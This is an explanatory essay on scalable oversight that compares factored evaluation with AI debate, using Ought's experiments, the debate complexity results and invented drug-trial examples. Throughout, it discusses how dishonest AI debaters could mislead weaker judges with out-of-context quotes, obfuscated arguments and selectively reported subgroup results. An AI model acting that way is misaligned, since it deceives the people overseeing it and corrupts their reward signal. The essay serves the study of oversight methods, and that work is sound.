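# Factored evaluation and debate: judging arguments one step at a time or as a whole

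## What the judge sees in factored evaluation and in debate

Factored evaluation and debate are two methods for judging an argument that is too long or too technical for the judge to check in full. The judge is a person, or an AI model weaker than the system whose work it reviews. In factored evaluation, several judges each assess one step of the argument without seeing the other steps, and a fixed rule combines their verdicts. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who usually reads the whole exchange, picks the winner. Researchers group both under scalable oversight, methods that let a weaker judge supervise work it could not check unaided.

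When developers train an AI system on a task with a checkable result, such as a numerical answer or code with automated tests, a program can determine whether the system earns a reward. Many tasks have no such result. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent could calculate hundreds of statistics for different subpopulations and then build its paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished work directly.

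People who rely on human experts face this difficulty too. *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a 2019 talk by the research non-profit Ought, gives the example of someone choosing between glasses and laser eye surgery. That person cannot quickly check the outcome, which may take years to show, or follow the experts' full reasoning. Paying for the answer that looks best does not help. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, compares this to hiring a physicist and letting a layperson's impression set the fee, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers.

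An AI system in training has the same incentive, because the judge's choice becomes its reward signal. A false positive, meaning a false claim that the judge accepts, rewards the system for a bad argument. A false negative is a true claim that the judge rejects. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) asks whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal of correctness than the answer alone, or than consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer without an opponent.

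### How the two methods work

Factored evaluation applies factored cognition, which Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines as breaking up sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into many small, mostly independent ones. Ought began by splitting up the work of producing an answer, then switched in 2019 to splitting up the work of checking one. In a progress update that year, Ought gave several reasons for the switch, including that checking an answer can be easier than producing it, as with a Sudoku, and that experts or AI systems that already produce good answers can keep producing them by any method.

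To divide an argument among judges, someone first lays it out as a claim tree, with a root claim at the top, the subclaims that support it below, and under those the evidence, often quotes from a document. A step is one inference, from subclaims or quotes to the claim directly above them. Each step goes to a judge who sees only that step. In Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the judge estimated the probability that the upper claim was true, given the material beneath it.

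An aggregation rule then turns the verdicts on steps into a verdict on the root claim. Ought used the weakest-link rule, which rejects the root claim if any step is judged invalid. This suited Ought's priority of avoiding false positives, but it also rejects some true claims. Suppose an argument for a true claim has four sound steps, and each judge independently rejects a sound step one time in ten. All four steps are accepted with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the method rejects the claim about a third of the time. Li and colleagues discuss a majority vote, which accepts a claim if most of its subclaims are accepted, so one mistaken verdict usually matters less.

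*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic form of debate. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and all the statements (the transcript) and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing flaws in the other's case. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question to test in each setting.

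AI researchers also use the word "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a problem in rounds and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* distinguishes these methods from debate with a judge, which is the only kind relevant here.

### One argument on four screens and in one transcript

The following example is invented. A clinical trial of a new drug has ended, and an AI system claims that the trial showed the drug lowered mortality. The trial report is long and technical, and the judges cannot read it. The root claim has three subclaims, and one quote from the report backs each of them. Four judges work separately, and each sees one row of this table:

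| Screen | Claim to judge | Material the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The trial showed that the drug lowered mortality. | The three subclaims below, which the judge is to take as true |
| Randomisation | A random draw decided which patients received the drug. | "A computer-generated sequence assigned 2,000 participants to drug or placebo." |
| Mortality | Mortality was lower in the treated group. | "At one year, 18 of 210 treated patients and 37 of 205 controls had died." |
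| Chance | The gap in mortality exceeds what chance would plausibly produce. | "The difference in one-year mortality was significant (p = 0.004)." |

The judge at the root screen decides whether the subclaims would together establish the root claim if they were true. She doesn't have to judge whether they are true. The judge at the mortality screen calculates that 18 deaths among 210 patients is 8.6 per cent and 37 among 205 is 18 per cent. The judge at the chance screen needs to know what a p-value is. Here it means that, if the drug made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about four times in a thousand.

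Ought's screens were about this small. Ought reported that a judge of the root step saw at most 400 characters of subclaims and 200 characters of rebuttal. The rebuttals were quotes that a second expert picked from the same text to undermine the step. In the drug example, each screen would show a rebuttal next to the supporting material if the second expert found one.

In a debate, the judge sees the same material in a single document. It opens with the question of whether the trial showed that the drug lowered mortality, followed by a yes from one debater, Alice, and a no from the other, Bob. Alice's opening statement lists all three subclaims and gives the three quotes. Bob replies with an objection and perhaps a quote of his own, Alice answers him, and they keep taking turns up to the limit. The judge reads the whole document and names a winner.

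The debate judge has not read the trial report either. When the source material is too large for the judge, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of it, which they cannot falsify. Ought's 2019 experiments had the same safeguard, so nobody could misreport a quote or its position in the text. Both methods therefore show judges genuine fragments of a document they will never read in full, but they differ in how many fragments one person sees.

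### A quote that covers only a subgroup

Now suppose the mortality quote comes from a passage about patients with diabetes. The words are genuine, but the quote leaves out a heading that restricts them to 415 patients. The p-value is also for the patients with diabetes. Across the whole trial, 141 of 1,000 treated patients and 144 of 1,000 controls died, so the drug made almost no difference to mortality and the root claim is false.

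Without rebuttals, the factored judges will very probably miss this. The quote on the mortality screen does show fewer deaths among treated patients, and a careful judge who saw only that line would accept the subclaim. The other three screens look fine too, so all four steps pass, and the false claim is accepted even under the strict weakest-link rule. The one clue is that the randomisation quote mentions 2,000 participants, while the deaths are out of 210 and 205. Anyone who read both lines might ask what happened to the other 1,585 people, but the two lines are on different screens.

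A second expert could correct the evaluation with a rebuttal. If the report contains a sentence with the overall death counts, it would easily fit into 200 characters and would probably settle the question on the mortality screen. But the report might give deaths only by group, in a table, or state the restriction to diabetes several paragraphs before the quote. Ought had this problem in its experiment with movie reviews. A short quote could make a false claim look likely when the full review made it very unlikely, and often no 200-character passage could correct it. Because rebuttals had to be quotes, the second expert also could not write that a piece of evidence was missing.

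The wording of the subclaim can make things worse, because "the treated group" might mean the treated patients with diabetes or all the treated patients. The quote supports the subclaim only on the narrow reading, and the subclaim supports the root claim only on the broad one. The judge at the mortality screen can take the narrow reading while the judge at the root screen takes the broad one, without either making an error they could have noticed. Barnes and colleagues expected this kind of problem with any method that separates part of an argument from the text around it.

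In the debate, Bob wins by finding the flaw. He has read the report, so he can explain that Alice's figures cover only patients with diabetes, quote the heading, and then quote the overall result if the report states one. The judge then has both readings of "the treated group" in one transcript. Even if Bob overlooks the heading, the judge might notice the mismatch between the 2,000 participants and the 415 patients, because both numbers appear there. Under Irving and colleagues' proposal, Bob needs to refute only one of Alice's points, however strong the others are, so he doesn't have to dispute the randomisation.

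Bob may still lose, because Alice can complain that his objection is unclear, answer a slightly different one, or go back to her most striking number. Barnes and colleagues often saw dishonest debaters do this in free-text debates between people, and judges found it hard to keep track of which objections had been answered. They responded by adding cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent that does not know what happened later in the debate. If Bob asks a copy of Alice from the start of the debate whether "the treated group" means everyone, the copy has to answer without knowing which half of her argument he will attack.

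Bob may also be unable to show a flaw. Suppose someone tested many subgroups and reported only the patients with diabetes, the kind of selective reporting that Li and colleagues worry about in research agents. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a drug that does nothing will produce on average one "significant" gap per twenty subgroups tested. If the report never mentions the other attempts, no quote from it reveals them. A rebuttal expert then has no evidence to cite, and Bob can voice a suspicion but cannot back it up. In a debate, his failure counts in Alice's favour, because the judge assumes that an opponent who could show a flaw would have done so. The same thing happens with an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can locate the few flawed steps.

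A comment on the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* calls the assumption at issue here "weak factored cognition". The assumption is that every question has a tree of smaller questions leading to the correct answer, in which a person can verify each answer at the bottom and each inference above it. The person must also never verify a wrong answer from correct answers below it. The mortality screen fails this last condition because the quote is accurate and the judge still passes a false subclaim. According to the comment, debate also relies on this assumption and needs debaters strong enough to find the whole tree.

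### Context, opposition and coverage

The table below compares the typical form of each method, with the drug trial as the example.

| | Factored evaluation of a claim tree | Debate with the full transcript |
|---|---|---|
| What is visible | One step: a claim, the material directly under it, any rebuttals | The question, both answers and every statement |
| Who selects it | The expert who builds the tree, plus a second expert if there are rebuttals | Both debaters, through what they assert, quote and attack |
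| Judgements needed | At least one per step: four here, or sixteen with four judges per step | One per debate |
| How the verdict comes about | An aggregation rule, such as weakest-link, combines the step verdicts | The judge picks a winner |
| How a flaw comes to light | A judge finds a step implausible, perhaps because of a rebuttal | The opponent points it out, or the judge notices a conflict between statements |

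Each column combines choices that a designer can make separately: how much context a judge sees, what role an opponent plays, and whether judges cover every step or follow only one line of argument.

Context is the easiest to vary. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. They argue that such a debate keeps its power in theory, but real people who see so little at once may make more mistakes. Barnes and colleagues had the judge decide who won a final round about one narrow claim, and read the earlier rounds only as far as necessary to understand it. The main proposal in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* has the judge score each statement as it arrives. So a debate judge need not weigh the whole exchange at once. Mathematical work on debate reduces the human's role the most. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive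 Proof* (2026) points out that in this work an algorithm does the verifying and consults a human for a few judgements. Those judgements count as correct by definition, so the mistake on the mortality screen cannot arise.

An opponent can object to steps and can also choose which step the judges look at. Ought's second expert only objected, and the judges went through every step regardless. In a debate, the opponent usually does both. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes described one debater as holding a tree of arguments in their head while the other searches it for a flawed leaf. If that search ends at a sound leaf, the judge has some reason to trust the rest of the tree.

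How much reason depends on how the opponent searches. Suppose that Bob has to pick one of Alice's three subclaims to inspect, and only the one about mortality is false. If Bob knows this, he will pick that one, but if he picks at random, he will find it one time in three. Li and colleagues design a protocol for the second case, in which the opponent draws subclaims at random, with odds that depend on the structure of the argument, and doesn't need to know which ones are false. Barnes and colleagues worried that the wrong person might make the choice, so as a precaution they let the dishonest debater choose which disputed objection to pursue.

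Covering every step takes much more work as trees grow. If each claim splits into *q* subclaims and the tree has *d* levels below the root, the lowest level holds *q*^*d* claims, so three subclaims per claim and five levels give 243. Ought reported that one of its trees ran for over two months in 2019 without reaching an answer, after 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people. Debates stay short because they follow a single path. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. They don't list the merits of every destination. The judge treats the one path as evidence about all the others, assuming that strong debaters would have taken a better path if there had been one.

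Factored evaluation can also follow a single path. After its experience with large trees, Ought introduced a variant called Most Interesting Branch, in which an honest and a malicious expert agreed to explore one path and accept each other's answers elsewhere. Each judge in those 2019 experiments still read at most 650 characters. Like a debate, the variant had two opposing experts and a single line of argument, but no judge saw the whole exchange.

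The presence of an opponent is therefore a poor way to tell the methods apart. Ought named distributed, stepwise evaluation as the main difference from debate as Irving and colleagues describe it, where the judge usually looks at everything before declaring a winner. On that view, the methods differ in how much context a judge sees and in whether different people judge different steps. An experiment comparing the two has to hold the rest fixed. If one group of judges gets isolated steps without rebuttals, another gets a full debate, and the debate judges do better, the cause could be either the wider context or the opponent's rebuttals.

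## What the theory promises if judges and debaters are ideal

The results of any debate experiment depend partly on how good the debaters and judges were. Theorists avoid this by assuming that both are ideal and working out which questions debate could then settle. They find that debate could settle a very large class of questions, because the judge can check a single line of argument instead of the whole tree of possible arguments.

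### One path as evidence about the tree

Irving and colleagues compare a debate to a game of Go. Whether an opening move is the best one depends on every way the game could continue, and nobody can look at them all. But a novice can watch two strong players finish one game, count the score, and take the result as evidence about the opening. If the loser could have made a better reply, a strong player would probably have found it. A debate is likewise one path through the tree of all possible points and counterpoints.

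This reasoning depends on some conventions that would seem odd in an ordinary discussion. In the holiday debate, Alice loses if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii after Bob has replied with Bali, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. The judge also shouldn't end the debate as soon as he feels sure, because he might feel sure of Bali when Bob names it and then sure of Alaska when Alice mentions the passport. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they see no further statement that would change the judge's mind.

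The debaters also need to be about equally strong. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he cannot refute, so his failure to refute her is poor evidence that she is right. Irving and colleagues propose having one model play both sides, which makes the debaters equally strong.

### What a perfect judge could settle

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes the claim precise. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Three classes of problem matter here:

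- P contains the problems that a procedure can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems where a procedure can check a "yes" in polynomial time if someone supplies the right evidence. Finding a delivery route under 500 km may be very hard, but anyone can add up the distances on a route they are given.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a procedure can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a game with a polynomial limit on its length is one example.

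Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure *H*, which reads a question *q* and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. Alice tries to get a yes and Bob a no. The reach of the game then grows with the number of statements:

| Statements | Alice can win if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) = 1 | P |
| One, from Alice | there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1 | NP |
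| Two, Alice then Bob | there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the length of *q* | there is a move *x*₀ such that for every reply *x*₁ there is a move *x*₂, and so on, such that *H* outputs 1 | PSPACE |

In the holiday question, *x* is Alice's destination, *y* is Bob's, and *H* outputs 1 if *x* is at least as good as *y*. Alice can win only with a destination that no reply beats.

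The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate solves the problem. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem has the alternating form in the last row. Alice makes the "there is" moves, Bob makes the "for every" moves, and *H* judges the result.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The designer picks a judge to suit the problem, and that judge applies *H* without error. The debaters always find the best move, however much computation that takes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude from it that, in theory, the judge need not be the bottleneck.

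Real debates also have length limits, which may be too short for the question. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. For example, if the question is who wins a long game and the debate allows 100 moves, Alice can claim that 100 moves won't settle it. Bob then plays to finish quickly while Alice plays to delay. If the game is still going after 100 moves, Alice has successfully defended her claim.

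### Counting primes with a single check

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the problem of counting the primes below some large number. For a small version, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). At each turn she has to split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob points to a half where her count is false.

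| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the count above it, then whether 15 is prime. It isn't, because 15 = 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but a false total always has at least one false half. If she had said six and split it correctly, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

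There are 82,025 primes among the numbers below 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A debate about that total takes 20 halvings of the range, so the judge checks 20 sums and tests one number for primality. Judges who went through the whole tree would have to check 1,048,575 sums and test 1,048,576 numbers. Each further doubling of the range adds one sum to the debate and doubles the work of checking everything.

Bob has to do the work that the judge avoids, because he can reliably pick the false half each time only if he knows the true counts. If Alice always puts her error in one half and Bob guesses, his chance of following the error through all 20 splits is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob never has to guess. With real debaters, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a dishonest debater can,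 with little computation, build an obfuscated argument that is intractable for an honest opponent to refute.

The same halving works for a long simulation. Alice reports the state at the end and at the midpoint, Bob disputes one half, and they repeat this on the disputed half until they disagree about a single step. This fails if the simulation includes random noise, because Alice could choose the noise so that each step looks plausible while the final result is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues point out that fixing the random numbers in advance restores the theorem, but they doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game, and they leave the problem open.

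### Judges who see little or understand little

The prime-counting judge never needs the whole transcript, because he can check a sum by looking at one count and the two counts below it. The theorem therefore still holds for a judge who sees only three statements of a 100-statement debate at a time, as long as each statement is of polynomial size, though people might judge worse that way. Similarly, in Go, an amateur can check that each move follows legally from the position before it and then count the final score.

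So the theory gives no reason to show an ideal judge the whole debate. Wider context helped in the drug trial because "the treated group" had two meanings and the judge could notice a mismatch between two lines. A count of the primes between 8 and 15 means the same thing whether or not the judge sees the rest of the debate. Whether real judges need the transcript depends on how often the arguments they evaluate resemble the drug trial.

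Irving and colleagues go further and imagine a judge who doesn't know what the words mean. Two debaters dispute a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute to one inference. Both accept that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique. Even without knowing what a functor is, a judge with basic mathematics can see that the conclusion follows and rule for Bob. Alice can't then blame an earlier statement, because she committed to where the *first* mistake was.

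Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, because people may be bad at checking inferences about things they don't understand, and a debater might slip in a step that looks logical but isn't. A judge in factored evaluation has the same difficulty whenever a step contains a technical term defined on another screen.

### Amplification and its near-equivalence to debate

Debate grew out of an attempt to understand another training method, amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes amplification as a loop. A person receives a hard question, splits it into subquestions, and gives each one to a separate copy of the current model. The person combines the subanswers into an answer, and the model is then trained to give that answer directly. At first the model is useless, so the person can answer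 only easy questions. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the model then learns to answer those too.

The main example compares two designs for a public transit system. The person asks which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits again into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Each copy of the model works on its own part, and the person decides how to weigh the results, which includes making value judgements. The split doesn't have to be efficient, and the subanswers only need to help somewhat, because even a small improvement gives the model something to learn from.

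Irving and colleagues call debate and amplification approximately equivalent because they correspond to two definitions of PSPACE. Debate corresponds to the definition by adversarial games of polynomial length, and amplification to the definition by recursion of polynomial depth. In amplification, the component that answers questions also resembles one debater, the one that asks subquestions resembles the opposing debater, and the one that checks how the subanswers combine resembles the judge. But the questioner learns to imitate human questions, while a debater learns to expose flaws in its opponent's argument.

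That exception affects how deep the tree must go. A two-statement debate can identify the best of 1,000 holiday destinations if the judge can compare any two. Amplification needs about ten rounds of pairwise comparison to work through the list, even if all the comparisons in a round run in parallel. This difference disappears if designers train the questioner to expose the answerer's errors. Debate also gives only one result for the whole game, while amplification gives feedback at each step. Irving and colleagues regard all of these as adjustable choices.

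Christiano gave a more direct argument in reply to *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), a forum question by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. He considered an ideal tree of people who each have a few minutes and can pass subquestions to others like them. The tree could work out the best play in a debate whose judge has the same few minutes, and such a judge could settle a debate about what the tree would answer. So in the limit, each method can reproduce the other's results.

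This equivalence concerns what ideal participants could compute. Real judges may make different mistakes under the two methods, and in the drug trial case they probably would.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

Amplification works only if people can split hard questions usefully. The factored cognition hypothesis is that they can, even when nobody working on a piece has much context. In Ought's thought experiment, you have 15 minutes to answer a question, with help from 100 fast copies of yourself who each have 15 minutes and report back instantly. If each copy has 100 copies of its own, 10,100 helpers are working on your question. The hypothesis is about which questions this hierarchy could answer that you couldn't answer alone.

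Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program split up the problems, and they say the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. They also acknowledge that solving the parts independently can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. The trained model can still consider the whole problem, since only its training signal comes from the split.

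Debate seems to need only weak factored cognition, in which a person can verify a tree of subquestions that someone else has found. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defined this version in his comment on Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. In the strong version, the person also has to find the right subquestions. Amplification needs the strong version, whereas in debate the debaters find the subquestions.

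Shah also explains why honesty should then win. The honest debater answers the question and states the subanswers that support the answer. The opponent must either concede or dispute one of the subanswers, and each dispute moves the debate one level down the tree. If the tree is finite and the debate is long enough, they reach a true claim that the judge can verify.

Demski found a gap in this proof. The opponent can ignore the subclaims and build a rival argument. In his example, one player defends 2 + 2 = 4 while the other argues that 2 + 2 is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 5 is one less. If the debate moves into the second player's argument, that player can keep splitting it in the same way and never reach the contradiction. The proof needs a rule that sends the debate into the honest player's tree of subclaims. Barnes and colleagues had debaters choose one claim for the next round, but Demski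 pointed out that a dishonest player could still steer the debate towards his own claims. Shah proposed exploring both players' arguments in parallel, which doubles the work.

### Demski's case for debate without it

Demski's first doubt, in his 2020 forum question, was about the judge. He imagined people who can add only two numbers and want the sum of a long list. Debaters could halve the list, as in the prime example, but the judge would end up with one small sum he can check and many subtotals he can't. If he believes only what he can verify, he still doesn't know the total. Christiano replied that the judge should assume a debater could have defended any claim the opponent left unchallenged, within the length of debate that remained. Christiano granted that this isn't true early in training, when opponents miss things.

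In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski avoids that assumption and supposes instead that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that shows the judge what is wrong with it. A bad defeater has a defeater too, and so on. The judge assesses each new statement on its merits. A debater gains 1 point for a statement that seems to defeat the previous one, and the other debater loses 2. A debater who concedes loses no further points.

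The unequal scores are meant to stop a losing debater from lying to stay in the debate. Suppose the debater can tell a convincing lie, the opponent will refute it if given a turn, and the debate ends before that turn with probability *p*. If a debater loses 1 point for a defeat, the lie earns 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p* points on average, so lying always raises the debater's score. If a debater loses 2 points, the lie earns 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half.

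This proposal works well for the drug trial. Bob's statement that Alice's figures cover only patients with diabetes is a defeater, and the judge can assess it from the heading Bob quotes, without anyone dividing the trial report into steps. The proposal fails for the prime count, where Bob can truthfully object that Alice has counted one prime too many in the upper half, but a judge who takes nothing on trust cannot tell whether he is right. Demski accepts this limitation. His argument supports debate for problems like those in NP, where the judge can check a full explanation once someone has found it, and he is unsure about PSPACE.

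Shah tried to show that the defeater assumption reintroduces factored cognition, because a chain of defeaters can form a tree. Demski replied with a case in which Plato had fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, but no surviving evidence shows it. "Fish" is then the correct answer to the question of what Plato ate, but no tree of arguments leads to it, so the defeater assumption can't guarantee a tree for every correct answer. Shah conceded the point.

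His other, more serious objection was that if true arguments also have convincing counterarguments, nothing in the game separates honest debaters from dishonest ones, and no scoring rule can fix that. The 2-point penalty could even protect liars. A debater who exposes a lie gains 1 point but then loses 2 if the liar has a convincing comeback, so exposing the lie raises the debater's expected score only if the chance of a comeback is below one half. Demski conceded that he had little argument left for the unequal scores. He still hoped that false counterarguments would be harder to find during training, but admitted that it would be difficult to become confident of this.

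Demski is right that debate can be useful without factored cognition, since a single explanation is enough to expose many flaws. But without factored cognition, a short debate can no longer settle a question about a million numbers, and the judges must still be able to recognise a good explanation.

### What the proofs take for granted about the judge

Human judges can show belief bias, which means they judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already believe, regardless of whether the logic is valid. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. His refutation might rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't, and a debate that follows one path has little room to defend that premise. The procedure *H* has no prior beliefs of this kind. Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies for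 human judges, including majority votes, training, and giving more weight to people who judge well. They leave open whether people are good enough judges for the theory to apply.

The proofs also need a simple rule for combining evidence. In the prime count, the rule is addition, so if the total is false, at least one part must be false too. Many real conclusions rest on several weak pieces of evidence, and refuting one may barely weaken the conclusion. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if someone has overstated it. They also suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, but they are not sure this works when the rule is more complicated than addition.

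Suppose three studies each double the odds that a drug works. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds by eight, but if all three followed the same patients, they may provide little more evidence than one study. Each study can be sound and accurately reported, so three judges who see one study each will find nothing wrong. The mistake is multiplying the odds as if the studies were independent, and the judge of that step can catch it only if someone tells her that they share patients.

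## People judging arguments one step at a time

In an experiment published in January 2020, Ought had people act as these isolated judges. The arguments were about film reviews by the American critic Roger Ebert, and people did all the work without machine learning. According to *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), the aim was to learn whether amplification, debate and related methods are viable.

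Ought let only the experts read the film reviews and hid them from the judges, because anyone who has read a review can judge a claim about it. This gave the experts an advantage like that of a strong AI system over a person. Ought had done the same in 2019 with album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes that set-up, in which an honest and a malicious expert gave rival answers about what the reviewer thought of the album. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing an answer, and each question started a new contest with a new judge.

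Ought hoped that trying to win would lead participants to good ways of questioning the experts. Many of the strategies they tried suited only the rules of that game or only album reviews. In October 2019 Ought wrote that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably on this task. It decided to have its own staff design the strategies and test them first on very small trees. William Saunders, then a research intern there, had already proposed a strategy in which the experts first write out a complete argument for each answer and the judges check it. The January 2020 experiment, which Saunders also worked on, has much the same form, but with one argument per review.

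### From a review to a verdict

For each trial, Ought drew a review at random. An expert read the whole review and wrote a root claim that they considered either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a claim tree to support the claim, even if it was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, added the rebuttal quotes.

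Each tree came in three versions:

- Depth 0 is the root claim alone.
- Depth 1 adds quotes that support the root claim directly, and rebuttal quotes. It has one step.
- Depth 2 puts subclaims between the root claim and the quotes. It has one step from the subclaims to the root claim and one more for each subclaim, or 4.2 steps on average.

At least four people judged each step, and each gave a probability and a written explanation. To reach a verdict, Ought first took a chosen percentile of the probabilities. For example, the 25th percentile of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent is 17.5 per cent, three quarters of the way from the lowest judgement to the next. Ought called the step valid if this figure was above a chosen threshold, and then applied the weakest-link rule.

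The percentile determines how much influence one sceptical judge has. At the 1st percentile, the figure for a step is almost exactly the lowest judgement, so any judge with strong doubts can make the step fail. At the 50th percentile, a step fails only if about half of the judges rate it below the threshold.

Ought built one tree for each of 51 film reviews. It said that it restricted its analysis to the 49 trees in which every step had at least four judgements. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. Participants made 2,722 judgements: 826 of root claims alone, 344 of depth-1 steps, and 1,552 of the 207 depth-2 steps. The depth-2 judgements average about 32 per review.

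### What judges could tell at each depth

At depth 0 the judges had no evidence to use. The median probability they gave was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between true and false, they were right about 20 of the 51 trees. Ought wanted this result because it means that the judges weren't relying on what they already believed about films, so any improvement at depths 1 and 2 came from the quotes and subclaims.

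They did do better. The table gives Ought's results at each depth with the best settings it found. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepts, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
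| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

At depth 2, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true. It made only one false positive, the error that Ought most wanted to avoid, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. A rule that rejected every claim would have been right 51 per cent of the time.

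The columns for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, although Ought had said it would analyse 49. They presumably include the two trees that lacked enough judgements at depth 2. This barely changes the figures, but the columns don't describe exactly the same set of arguments.

A more serious problem is that Ought chose its settings using the same trees whose results it reported. For each depth, it searched for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall with precision above 0.80. The depth-0 column shows how much better this can make results look. Those judges had no evidence, yet the search found a setting with perfect precision, because that setting accepted only two claims and both happened to be true. Ought had set a threshold before the experiment, based on earlier work, but dropped it because the set-up had changed too much for the comparison to be useful.

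Even if the settings had been fixed in advance, 11 claims, 10 of them true, would be a small sample. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of true claims runs from about 0.59 to nearly 1. Finding out how well the 1st percentile and the 23 per cent threshold work would require applying them to new trees, which Ought did not report doing.

### The same judgements under other settings

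Ought acknowledged this weakness and published the depth-2 results for three other settings. The last two rows of the table are invented examples that show how the settings treat two steps with four judgements each.

| | 1st percentile, threshold 29% | 25th percentile, threshold 50% | 50th percentile, threshold 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Recall | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
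| Precision | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A step judged 20, 70, 85 and 95% | Fails (21.5%) | Passes (57.5%) | Passes (77.5%) |
| A step judged 35, 60, 80 and 90% | Passes (35.75%) | Passes (53.75%) | Fails (70%) |

Precision is 0.90 with the first setting and 0.60 with the other two. Since 24 of the 49 claims are true, accepting claims at random would give a precision of about 0.49, so 0.60 is a small improvement. None of the three settings is obviously unreasonable, and someone choosing before seeing any data might well have picked the median, which gave the worst accuracy.

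The two invented steps show why this happens. Their average judgements are almost the same, 67.5 and 66.25 per cent, but one step has a single strong doubter and the other has two milder ones. When judges disagree this much, the verdict depends on which judges' doubts the rule counts.

Ought had expected that taking several judgements would correct for occasional mistakes, but different people gave widely different probabilities for the same step. The judges also tended to believe what they read. Their average judgement was above 50 per cent for most steps, including steps whose claim the expert had written to be false, so using averages would have given Ought more false positives. For some true claims, nearly every judge gave a high probability, but the judges never rejected a false claim as unanimously.

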